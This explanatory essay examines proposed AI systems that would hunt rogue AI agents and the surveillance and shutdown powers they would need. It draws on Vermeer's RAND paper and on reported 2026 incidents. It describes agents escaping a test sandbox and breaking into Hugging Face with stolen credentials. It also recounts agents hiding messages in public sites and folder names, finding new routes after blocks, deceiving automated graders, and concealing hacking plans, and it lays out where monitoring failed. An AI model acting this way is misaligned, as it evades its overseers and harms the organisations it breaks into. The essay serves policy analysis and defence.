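# The surveillance and shutdown powers an AI hunter of rogue agents would need, and their risks

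## What is an AI hunter, and what would it hunt?

An AI hunter is an AI system that searches for rogue AI agents on machines it does not own and acts to stop them, mostly without waiting for human approval. Security companies already sell narrower tools that stop agents inside one customer's network. A hunter that could search the world's computers is only a proposal, and no government or company has publicly claimed to have built one. Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the US think tank RAND, published a description of about a page in November 2025.

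### The terms

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act. It can run commands, open network connections, write files and send messages, and it works toward a goal over many steps. A rogue agent is an AI agent acting outside the control of its developer (the company that trained the model) and its operator (whoever deployed the agent), whatever the reason.

An agent might go rogue because it has acquired aims that nobody gave it, or because it took an ordinary instruction further than anyone expected. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet*, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi of Rice University gives the example of an agent told to collect data, which may break into websites because it cannot get the data otherwise. An agent that a criminal directs at a bank is not rogue in this sense, because its operator is in control, but the traffic of the two agents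 might look much the same from outside.

In computer security, a privilege is a technical or legal permission to see or change something on a computer system. An ordinary user can typically open their own files, while an administrator can open everyone's and halt any program. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is asking for access. Telemetry is a system's record of its own activity, such as logins, network connections and processor use. A thief who copies an employee's key gains that employee's privileges, and the thief's activity then appears in the telemetry under the employee's name. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI software platform, according to *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News.

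Unlike the products now on sale, a hunter would enter strangers' machines without their consent. In November 2026 the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike launched a kill switch that lets a customer's security team terminate a misbehaving agent, block it from restarting and cut its network access, as Cybernews reported in *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. The customer chooses to install the product, and the customer's own staff decide when to use it.

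### Vermeer's hunter/killer AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone, on short notice and with worldwide effect, against a rogue AI that has already escaped. In its scenario, the AI has spread across the globe or soon will, and someone has already established that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. The AI might have some control over both digital and physical systems, and it might survive without human maintainers. The incidents of 2026 fall far short of this scenario. The paper covers only options with global reach, so it excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

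RAND had rehearsed a related emergency the month before. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, summarises four runs of an exercise in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

The alternatives in Vermeer's paper are so bad that they make the hunter look better than it would on its own. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out the electronics the AI runs on. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and other nuclear powers would probably read the launches as a first strike. Another is to shut down the internet. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 active exchange points, where networks connect,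 and there are more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the rogue AI. People would still have to remove it and organise the work without the internet.

That leaves what Vermeer calls tool AI. One version, "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, ideally with a kill switch for afterwards. The other is hunter/killer AI, which would spread to the systems where the rogue AI has lodged itself and eradicate it there. Vermeer gives it three minimum requirements:

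- It can break into new systems, establish itself there persistently and run its own processes.
- It can disrupt, contain or eradicate a rogue AI that adapts to attack and has considerable computing resources of its own.
- It remains under human control, or is "effectively aligned with humans".

Vermeer treats the ability to break in as the easy part. He reasons that if a rogue AI has advanced hacking skills, the technology behind them exists, and a defender could presumably use it too. This is plausible but a little hasty, because the skills might belong to one company's model that the government wanting a hunter cannot access, and turning a capable model into a dependable hunter takes more time than the scenario allows. In his discussion of digital vermin, Vermeer adds that the rogue AI might have secured the machines it holds against newcomers. A hunter would also have to enter machines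 without permission and stay there, as malicious software does. Vermeer does not dwell on the consequence, which is that a computer's owner would have no obvious way, at the moment of entry, to tell a hunter from the rogue AI it was hunting.

Vermeer's main doubt concerns the other two requirements. He suspects that a hunter able to defeat the rogue AI may be impossible to keep under human control. A rogue AI acts without asking anyone. A hunter without the same independence might be unable to keep up, and each restriction that keeps it safe could also slow it down. Suppose a hunter finds a copy of the rogue on a hospital's server and must wait for a person to decide whether it may stop the process. The wait protects the hospital from a mistake, but it also gives the rogue time to copy itself elsewhere. Vermeer considers adding a separate guardrail AI to keep the hunter in bounds, but he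 sees the same problem there, since the guardrails might leave the hunter too constrained to win.

Vermeer classifies the hunter as tool AI, which he defines as narrow models "for which agency has been removed or restricted". But a few paragraphs later he says that the hunter might need the same independence and agency as its opponent. If he is right, it hardly fits his definition of a tool, and calling it one is no reason to feel reassured.

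Vermeer does see a way the hunter might win despite the handicap of human control. A rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power piecemeal from scattered devices, fighting their defences as it went, while the hunter could run on whole data centres set aside by its operators. Vermeer notes that this advantage matters only if capability depends on available compute. It probably does for analysing large amounts of telemetry or searching software for flaws. Compute matters less when the obstacle is a machine with no known flaw and an owner who refuses entry. Extra compute can at most offset the disadvantage of restrictions, and somebody still has to design restrictions that reliably constrain the hunter.

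Vermeer judges AI tools more likely to work than the nuclear or internet options, but calls them "highly speculative". He warns that a hunter could cause unintended harm, escape control, or contain weaknesses that the rogue AI could exploit. His main broader lessons are that governments should coordinate before a crisis and that preventing one matters most. His list of requirements does not include telling a copy of the rogue AI from a legitimate program. That may be a fair simplification in a paper on last resorts, but any real hunter would face this problem on every machine it examined.

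### A military relative

The US Army is seeking a weapon that shares part of this design. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, used documents obtained by The Intercept to reveal a US Army Cyber Command programme, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, for autonomous agents that would hack the country's adversaries. In one scenario, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), the agent starts on a single laptop, independently finds other targets on the same network, and builds copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 computer. The Army defines neutralising a target as disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it from the system. After neutralising its targets, the agent destroys itself, ideally before the victim notices.

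ECHOTRIBBLE is designed to attack the Army's adversaries, not rogue AI. Its operators can set in advance what and where it attacks, and no one outside the programme knows whether a working version exists. It still illustrates the conflict between capability and control that worries Vermeer. The nonprofit developing the tool with the Army states that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight", and it is designed to report back as little as possible. The Army has therefore chosen capability over control before anyone has shown that the tool works. A hunter with global reach would also routinely have to pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on the way to its targets, a risk that experts raised with The Intercept about agents like ECHOTRIBBLE.

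### Why the idea became topical in 2026

In the attack on Hugging Face, eight months after Vermeer's paper, OpenAI's agents left a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, responded on 12 September 2026 with an essay calling on the industry to slow down, Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*.

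Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. His concern is what the same conduct would mean in stronger systems. The agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and some had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Amodei reasons that a swarm with similar misalignment and greater capabilities could do catastrophic damage, and that capabilities are rising fast. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. (A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker directs together.)

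Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. All three aim to stop dangerous agents from escaping, and he did not propose a hunter. But his forecast raises the question Vermeer had asked, because if a persistent botnet of agents did form, somebody would have to remove it from millions of machines. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI systems "pointed in the right direction" are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. That supports AI-assisted defence in general, which could mean only faster repair of software flaws. It does not endorse a system that enters other people's computers.

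### The sceptics

Many security specialists rejected the forecast, and some also rejected the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that OpenAI's agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He considered the test environment's security extremely lax and said the agents communicated with one another because their training had rewarded them for it. Gulf News reported that Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the attack an example of negligence. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that the attack happened during a hacking test with the agents' safety classifiers, which block dangerous behaviour, switched off.

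This explanation of the escape is persuasive, and it suggests that better test environments would be a cheaper remedy than a hunter. It is less useful once an agent has escaped, because an agent that got out through negligence is still outside its developer's control. Amodei also says that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, so carelessness could well keep producing rogue agents.

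Another objection is that the internet is too varied for anyone to take over. Misra told CBS News that it runs on millions of routers from different manufacturers with different operating systems, and that "there is no central switch to flip". Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify says the useful question is what "take over" would mean in practice. Misra and Dhamani are more convincing on the literal claim, particularly since Amodei gave few details of how a takeover would unfold. But serious harm would require much less. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect, and Vardi similarly says a disaster need not involve the whole internet. None of these expert judgements rests on a measurement. The variety Misra describes would also obstruct a global hunter, which would have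 to get into the same range of machines.

The strongest objection probably concerns computing power. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that the most capable models need massive data centres just to run and that little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says a swarm's constant need for models and compute offers a clear means of control that has never existed for ordinary botnets, which cost their owners almost nothing once the devices are hijacked. If a swarm relies on a commercial model, the provider can monitor it and cut it off, and if it runs an openly available model, someone has to pay for the hardware.

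Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes how an agent might escape control. It could contact a cloud provider and arrange to run on rented machines, either paying for the service itself or hiding in an unwitting customer's account. From there it could hack more hardware or obtain money such as Bitcoin. Thickstun accepts that the situation would be different if models could copy themselves onto other systems, because an agent shut down in one place would reappear in another, perhaps in a country where nobody could reach it. He considers that completely unrealistic with present models.

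Their disagreement affects whether anyone needs a hunter. If Thickstun is right, a capable rogue agent can run in few places, most of them large data centres whose owners can search for it themselves. Vermeer's hunter would then have its greatest advantage in computing power where it was least needed. If agents can operate as Aguirre describes, by renting computing power or hiding in someone else's account, a search would have to cover cloud accounts and payments as well as the machines themselves.

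## What would a hunter need to watch?

Suppose an agent escapes and survives in the way Aguirre describes. It earns money by selling small programming jobs online under an invented name, rents a machine from a cloud provider, copies itself to more machines and exchanges messages with the copies. Every step leaves a record, but the records are split among the bank, the cloud provider and the network operators, and normally nobody combines them. A hunter would need access to all of them to do so, which would also give it the records of everyone else who uses the same bank, cloud provider and networks.

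### Money

The imagined agent's customers pay into a bank account. The bank keeps whatever name and identity documents the account holder supplied, and the date, amount and counterparty of every payment. Banks already search these records for signs of fraud and money laundering. A US bank that detects a suspicious transaction generally has 30 days to report it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury Department, and the law forbids the bank from telling the customer.

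Reports of this kind would be the easiest financial source for a hunter to use, since a government agency already gathers them in one place, but they suit the task badly. Thirty days is a long time when software might copy itself within hours. Banks also look for patterns of human crime, and raise many false alarms even then, while an agent with a steady income from programming could look like any freelancer. To search for agents specifically, a hunter would need the payment records themselves, which would also reveal ordinary customers' rent, medical bills and political donations.

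If the agent takes Bitcoin instead, its payments appear on a public ledger that lists every transfer with its time, its amount and the addresses at either end. An address is a string of characters with no name attached. Exchanges, the companies that trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money, hold the names, and many countries require them to check their customers' identities. A hunter could therefore follow the coins without anyone's permission, but it would need an exchange's customer records to link them to a person. It could then also see that person's other payments from the same address, and some of the dealings of everyone who had traded with them.

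### The rented machine

When the agent opens a cloud account, the provider typically records a name, an email address, a phone number and a means of payment, and usually checks them less strictly than a bank would. If the agent gives a false name and it passes, the provider's file looks the same as a genuine customer's. A hunter might detect the false name by comparing the file with bank records and other providers' files, but it would have to check every customer this way because it could not know in advance which file was false.

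Login records list which account signed in, when, from what network address and with which credential. They help a hunter unless the agent uses someone else's account, in which case they are misleading. In July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and passed them on to other agents, according to OpenAI's technical report on the attack. To recognise an intruder using someone else's credential, a hunter would need to know when each account's owner normally works, from where and on which files. When the owner is a person, this amounts to a record of their working day.

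Processor use reveals less about people, because a provider can measure how hard a customer's processors are working without opening any files. Large models keep specialised chips busy, so these figures could rule out most small machines, but they could not distinguish a rogue agent from a start-up that runs a chatbot. To find out which model is running, someone would have to inspect the machine's memory or disks, which on a hospital's account hold patient records.

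Rogue agents can also operate from a genuine customer's machine. During the July attack, an agent broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was running without any login requirement. The agents then used it as a relay. The customer was real, and presumably so was the payment, so no identity check or bank record would have pointed to an agent. To detect the agents, a hunter would have had to watch the activity inside the customer's machine or the traffic leaving it.

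### Copies and messages

To copy itself completely, the imagined agent has to move its model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. For the largest models, these can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. Network operators could see a transfer of that size in their connection records, which list the two network addresses, the time, the duration and the amount of data, but none of the contents. However, a transfer that large could also be a backup or one of the model downloads people make from Hugging Face every day. The same records would show a hunter which households had contacted which clinics, churches and newspapers.

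Messages between the copies are smaller and harder to find. Most websites now use encryption, which scrambles the contents between a user's device and the website's server. A network operator between the two cannot read the contents but still sees the addresses, timing and volume, and often the name of the site. The scrambling ends at the server, so the company that runs the service can usually read what it stores. With end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices can unscramble the messages. A hunter that needed the contents would therefore have to get them from the service or a device, or find a stretch of cable where the data travel unencrypted.

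*Annex 7* summarises the allegations that followed Edward Snowden's leaks from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In a joint programme, the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, allegedly tapped cables that carried unencrypted data between the data centres of Google and Yahoo. During one 30-day period in 2012–13, 181 million records reportedly went from a British collection point to the United States. The document also describes the collection of almost 200 million text messages a day in 2011, which were useful partly because they included notices of credit card payments. So a hunter with access only to networks could still end up holding financial data.

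The July agents' traffic would have looked ordinary in most connection records. The agents controlled machines inside Hugging Face through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. A program on each captured machine fetched new commands from the dataset every five seconds and posted the results there. A connection record would have shown a Hugging Face machine connecting to a Hugging Face website.

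Other OpenAI agents left messages for one another on wiki-style sites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site, and in a university's link-shortening tool, according to a Reuters investigation described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. A hunter looking for such messages would have to read small websites everywhere as well as the traffic of large companies. The pages are public, but the hunter would also need the site owners' private logs to help show who wrote on them.

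### Why coverage tends to grow

Partial coverage is less useful than it sounds, because one surviving copy might be enough for the agent to start again. Suppose a hunter watches 90 per cent of the places where the agent could run and always finds the copies there. If the agent puts ten copies in places chosen at random, the chance that at least one lands somewhere unwatched is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. At 99 per cent coverage, the chance falls to about 10 per cent with ten copies, but it is about 63 per cent with 100. A capable agent would do better than these figures if it could learn which providers or countries were unwatched, because it would put copies there instead of choosing at random, and a single gap would be enough. Whoever runs the hunter would therefore always have a reason to ask for access to more providers and countries.

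The worry about agents that spread in this way is a few years old. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can act on their own, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes a sequence of events in which replicating rogue agents emerge and cause harm. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary of the post, authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down stealthy clusters of such agents. METR nevertheless gave a separate test threshold for this threat a lower priority than tests of general autonomy and adaptation. In doubting that shutdown would be practical, METR presumably assumed that authorities would have roughly their present powers. A global hunter would be an attempt to remove that limit by watching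 far more.

Later work suggests that rogue agents are more likely to hide inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's study of whether models could start rogue deployments there. The suggested motive is that training rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they can find, and more computing power helps them do so. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. An agent that runs unnoticed on its developer's hardware doesn't need to earn money or rent anything, so it leaves no bank records. The July agents also relied on leaked credentials and public services rather than purchases. This weakens the case for watching payments and strengthens the case for watching AI companies. To watch a company, a hunter would need its cooperation and would see its trade secrets.

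The July attack also offers some evidence that agents find other routes when something blocks them. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the software service its agents had been using to reach the internet, removed a shared credential and closed the known routes. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents had found another way out. They also began leaving messages for one another in folder names instead of in files.

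That is evidence of agents getting round obstacles, which is not quite the same as fleeing observation. OpenAI found little sign that the agents had tried to thwart human reviewers, although they did try to deceive the automated graders. METR's separate investigation found that agents had tried to keep their hacking plans secret, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. We can still only infer whether agents would systematically seek out unwatched countries. The problem would be smaller if Thickstun is right that few data centres could host a capable model. Each move to a new provider would also create new records.

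### The Hugging Face attack as a detection case

The attack began in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a sealed environment that the agents later left. From inside, the agents could reach Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They used it as a message board and later as a route to the internet. The table traces the detections using OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

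| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | From which records | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | Agents' message-board activity and forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response were still unaware of the message board's significance |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders | An alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points in turn | They traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary |
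| 5 July | OpenAI's responders | An outage alert, then an unauthorised user account and added scripts in Artifactory | They rebuilt Artifactory, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | Correlated signals in its security telemetry | It removed the intruder and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI | An alert about unusual identity-related requests from Artifactory's accounts | It stopped the running ExploitGym tests |
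| 20 July | Both companies | Stolen credentials, a hostname and a storage account that appeared in both investigations | They realised that they were investigating the same incident |

Some OpenAI staff had seen misbehaviour more than six weeks before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these incidents as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A hunter with more telemetry would not obviously have helped, since the records already existed and responders had identified the message board by late June. An automated system might have connected the alerts sooner, but it might also have made the same mistake as the on-call staff, because hacking activity looks normal during a hacking test.

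*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, said that OpenAI took about a week to realise its agent was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. An OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" but did not name any. OpenAI's own report broadly confirms the timing and says the crucial alert came six days after the attack ended. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack affected its data.

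Hugging Face, by contrast, had too many weak signals. In its later technical timeline, the company counted about 17,600 actions by the intruder, most of which led nowhere, and its defenders had to correlate thousands of faint events across several systems. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped flag the intrusion. When staff then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests, so the staff ran an openly available model on their own servers, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. A global hunter would instead collect such logs from many companies in one place, along with any working credentials they contained.

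The match on 20 July needed very little data. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' files, and the hostname and the storage account confirmed the link. Companies could exchange details like these, perhaps through searches that protect privacy, without opening their systems to anyone. I would not rely heavily on this as an argument against wider surveillance, though, because the match came a week after the attack had ended.

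OpenAI now also monitors its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly there about deceiving the graders, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the case, when it knew what to look for. Only whoever runs a model has this record. An outside hunter would have to get it from the AI company, possibly along with customers' conversations, and if the agent had moved its model elsewhere, there would be no company to ask. An AI used to review the reasoning may also trust it too readily. METR used models similar to the rogue agents in its review, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' explanations.

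### How long other discoveries took

The delays that the press reported for 2026 measure different things. By the dates in OpenAI's report, 72 days passed between 8 May, when an agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, and the alert of 19 July. That is the time until OpenAI began to contain the problem, but people inside the company had seen parts of it much earlier. The report's timeline dates the first file that agents wrote to Artifactory to 20 April, and counting from then gives 90 days.

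An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency responsible, which would be 10 September if counted from 18 June. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models "took actions we did not intend", but the 84-day figure doesn't show when it discovered the intrusion.

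Google took about four months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May. It confirmed the hacks on 18 September, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, so Google may have known about them long before then. Transluce, an outside research lab, took about as long to report failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts dated from 28 May and 9 June, and Transluce reported them on 28 September, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Transluce still could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI's agents.

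Anthropic's longest delay was in detection. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three intrusions, PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported. It found them through its own transcripts, not a victim's complaint, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. The AI-run search missed a fourth case from January, which ITPro says staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Finding that case took about seven months, even though Anthropic had complete access to its own records.

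Monitoring can be much faster when a company knows what to look for. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past network filters to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic kill switch then failed.

Slow discovery creates pressure to keep records longer. XKEYSCORE, an NSA system for searching intercepted communications, stored contents for 3 to 5 days and connection data for 30 to 45 days as of 2009 (Marquis-Boire, Greenwald and Lee, 2015, *XKEYSCORE*). With those limits, a hunter would have lost the earliest network traces in all of these slow cases before discovery. It would need to store months of records, mostly about people who had nothing to do with any agent.

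### What US agencies recommend monitoring

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It recommends ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The document uses "super intelligence", the official US term for AI since that autumn, without implying any particular level of ability.

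National Law Review summarises the monitoring advice, which covers four layers:

- **The model:** its reasoning and outputs.
- **The harness:** the software that connects the model to its tools.
- **The host:** the machine on which the agent runs.
- **The network:** the connections that the agent makes.

The agencies also recommend canaries, which are traps that raise an alarm when an agent strays outside its intended boundaries. Agents should have no access to the monitors or their logs, and operators should assume that a model's output might contain an attack on the monitor reading it. That last precaution seems wise given METR's experience with credulous AI reviewers.

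An AI company can watch all four layers because it owns or rents them. An outside hunter would start without access to any of them, and the practices don't authorize anyone to search a stranger's machine. Their definition of an incident is also narrower than a hunter's task because it covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. It excludes cases where a criminal hijacks an agent through hidden instructions.

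Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The lack of a separate layer for identity records supports this criticism. These records show who issued a credential, to whom, and where someone has since used it. A company under attack cannot see the model's reasoning or its harness, and often sees only a login with a valid credential. OpenAI's decisive alert on 19 July came from identity-related activity, and OpenAI is now adding identity and access records to its standard monitoring. A hunter that monitored the same records would know who has access to what at every organisation it covered.

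### MonsterMind

An older proposal for automated defence raised the question of how much to watch. In 2014, Snowden told Wired about MonsterMind, an NSA programme that would constantly look for traffic patterns of known or suspected foreign cyberattacks and could fire back without human involvement. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* describes it as planned, not running. The public account rests on Snowden's word, and AFP reported that the NSA declined to comment.

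Snowden argued that the NSA could identify malicious traffic only by analysing all traffic, which meant "we have to be intercepting all traffic flows." Infowarrior's repost of the Wired article, *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously*, explains that this is necessary because an algorithm has to learn what normal traffic looks like before it can pick out the abnormal. Snowden believed this violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution because it meant seizing private communications without a warrant. AFP described the scope as virtually all private communications entering the United States from overseas.

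He was probably right about the breadth, since software cannot compare suspicious traffic with normal traffic it has no access to. But MonsterMind may not have needed to read every message, because connection records are often enough to spot an attack that floods a target with data. Those records would have helped much less against the July agents, whose commands passed through an ordinary dataset on a trusted website. A hunter of rogue agents would therefore have more reason than MonsterMind to read the contents of messages, and it would need them from every country where an agent could rent a machine.

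## What would a hunter need the power to do?

Once a hunter has found a rogue agent, it could do anything from emailing the machine's owner to cutting off a data centre. Most of these powers already exist, but different people hold them. A bank can freeze an account, a cloud provider can switch off a rented machine, and an administrator can delete a program. A global hunter would need either the cooperation of all these people or the means to act without it.

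### From an alert to a network shutdown

The table lists the powers from mildest to most severe, but the order is approximate because the harm depends on the target. For example, freezing a small company's payroll account can do more damage than deleting a program from a spare laptop.

| Power | Who typically holds it today | Can they undo it? | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert the owner | Anyone who can find a contact address | There is little to undo, though the alert may tip off the agent | Almost nobody |
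| Block a connection | Network operators, and owners on their own equipment | Yes, quickly | Everyone who uses the blocked address or service |
| Revoke a credential | Whoever issued it | Yes, by issuing a new one | The person and all the programs that rely on it |
| Freeze an account or payment | Banks, exchanges and cloud providers, sometimes on a court's order | Yes, but missed payments and lost business remain | The account holder, and anyone waiting for money or using a service run from the account |
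| Stop a process | The machine's administrator; a cloud provider can halt the whole rented machine | Usually, by restarting it, though unsaved work is lost | Users of the program |
| Enter a machine without consent | Some police and intelligence agencies, within legal limits | No. The intruder can leave, but the owner cannot be sure what it copied or left behind | The owner, and everyone whose data are on the machine |
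| Delete or alter software | The administrator, and software makers through updates | Only with a good backup | Everyone who depends on the machine |
| Cut off a data centre or network | Its operator, its power supplier and some governments | The connection can come back, but the harm done meanwhile may not be repairable | All its customers, and their customers |

A hunter often needs deeper access to reduce the damage to bystanders, because the milder powers are often imprecise. During the July attack, commands reached the captured machines through a dataset on Hugging Face's site. An outside network operator could hardly have blocked that dataset alone, because encryption hides which page a machine is reading. It would have had to block all of Hugging Face, whereas Hugging Face could delete the dataset. OpenAI's agents broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, and freezing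 that customer's account would have halted the customer's business along with the agents. Stopping only the agents' processes would have spared the customer, but someone would first have had to look inside the machine to find them.

Revoking a credential is easy, and sometimes it happens automatically. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire after a set time. But an agent may already have used a credential to install another way in, which a new password would not remove. A stopped process may also start again, because the agent may have set up another program to restart it. To make sure the agent was gone, a hunter would need to delete files on every machine where a copy could survive.

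### Machines whose owners have not agreed

Some owners of those machines would happily let a hunter in, but others don't know that anything is wrong. If an agent has hijacked an office server that nobody has looked after for years, a hunter can send an alert, but perhaps nobody reads that mailbox, or the agent reads the alert first and moves to another machine. If the agent rents a machine under an invented name, the agent is the customer whose permission the hunter would need. The cloud provider could still agree to a search, unless it is careless, hostile to the hunter's government or content to keep a paying client.

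Owners can also have good reasons to refuse. A hospital may not want outside software near its patient records, and a Brazilian bank may not want a US agency's hunter on its servers. But if the hunter respected every refusal, the agent could hide on the systems of owners who refused.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, imagines a rogue AI that splits its weights into pieces and saves them on many consumer devices. A small program with credentials for those devices monitors the news. When the authorities appear to be relaxing their emergency measures, the program reassembles the AI and restarts it. The owners notice nothing, so a hunter that waited for their invitation would probably never examine the devices.

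This is the best argument for letting a hunter enter machines without consent, but it is a narrow one. Gruetzemacher admits that a model spread over consumer devices might need excessive computation and respond very slowly. The agent would also need to have credentials for many devices beforehand. If Thickstun is right that few data centres can host a capable model, the hidden pieces would be nearly harmless until they reached one of those data centres, where an owner willing to cooperate could be watching for them. The hunter would then need to enter machines without consent to remove every piece, but perhaps not to prevent the agent from doing serious harm. The argument becomes much stronger if small models become capable enough to run a dangerous agent on an ordinary computer.

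DARPA, the US military's research agency, sought software with this kind of access to use against botnets. Its programme HACCS (Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems) aimed to develop autonomous software that would enter infected networks and neutralise the infection, with as few side effects as possible on the machines it entered. Botnets are easier to target than rogue agents in one respect, because copies of the same malicious program often share recognisable code that no honest user wants on their machine. A rogue agent might run on the same openly available model as thousands of legitimate businesses, so deleting the model wherever it appeared would harm all of them. HACCS is evidence that the US military took the idea seriously, but a research goal doesn't show that the software can be made to work safely.

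### Acting before a human approves

A delay matters more the faster an agent can copy itself. Suppose its weights fill 500 gigabytes. Transferring them takes about 67 minutes at one gigabit per second and less than seven at ten gigabits per second. If each copy made another every hour and always found a suitable machine, one copy would become 256 after eight hours. These speeds are assumed, and growth would stop much sooner if suitable machines were scarce or their owners noticed the load.

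To win, a hunter must stop copies of a rogue agent faster than new ones appear. If a copy survives for time L before the hunter stops it, and needs time T to make another, it leaves about L/T new copies. The number of copies shrinks only if L/T is below 1. L is the total time the hunter takes to notice the copy, decide what to do, and carry out the decision.

Human approval affects only the time taken to decide. If noticing takes weeks, as it did in several of the cases of 2026, removing a half-hour wait for approval makes practically no difference. If noticing takes 15 minutes and copying takes an hour, noticing and a half-hour wait together take 45 minutes, so L/T is 0.75 before adding the time to carry out the stop. The wait determines whether the stop comes in time only when noticing is already fast and the decision is slow.

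That combination occurred at OpenAI in September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot, although nobody has suggested that it was copying itself. A person was looking at the alert within 20 minutes, but staff were unsure whether to stop the run, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. If the model had been copying itself every hour, L/T would have been nearly 3. A clear rule about who decides, and when, could have avoided most of that delay while keeping a person in the process.

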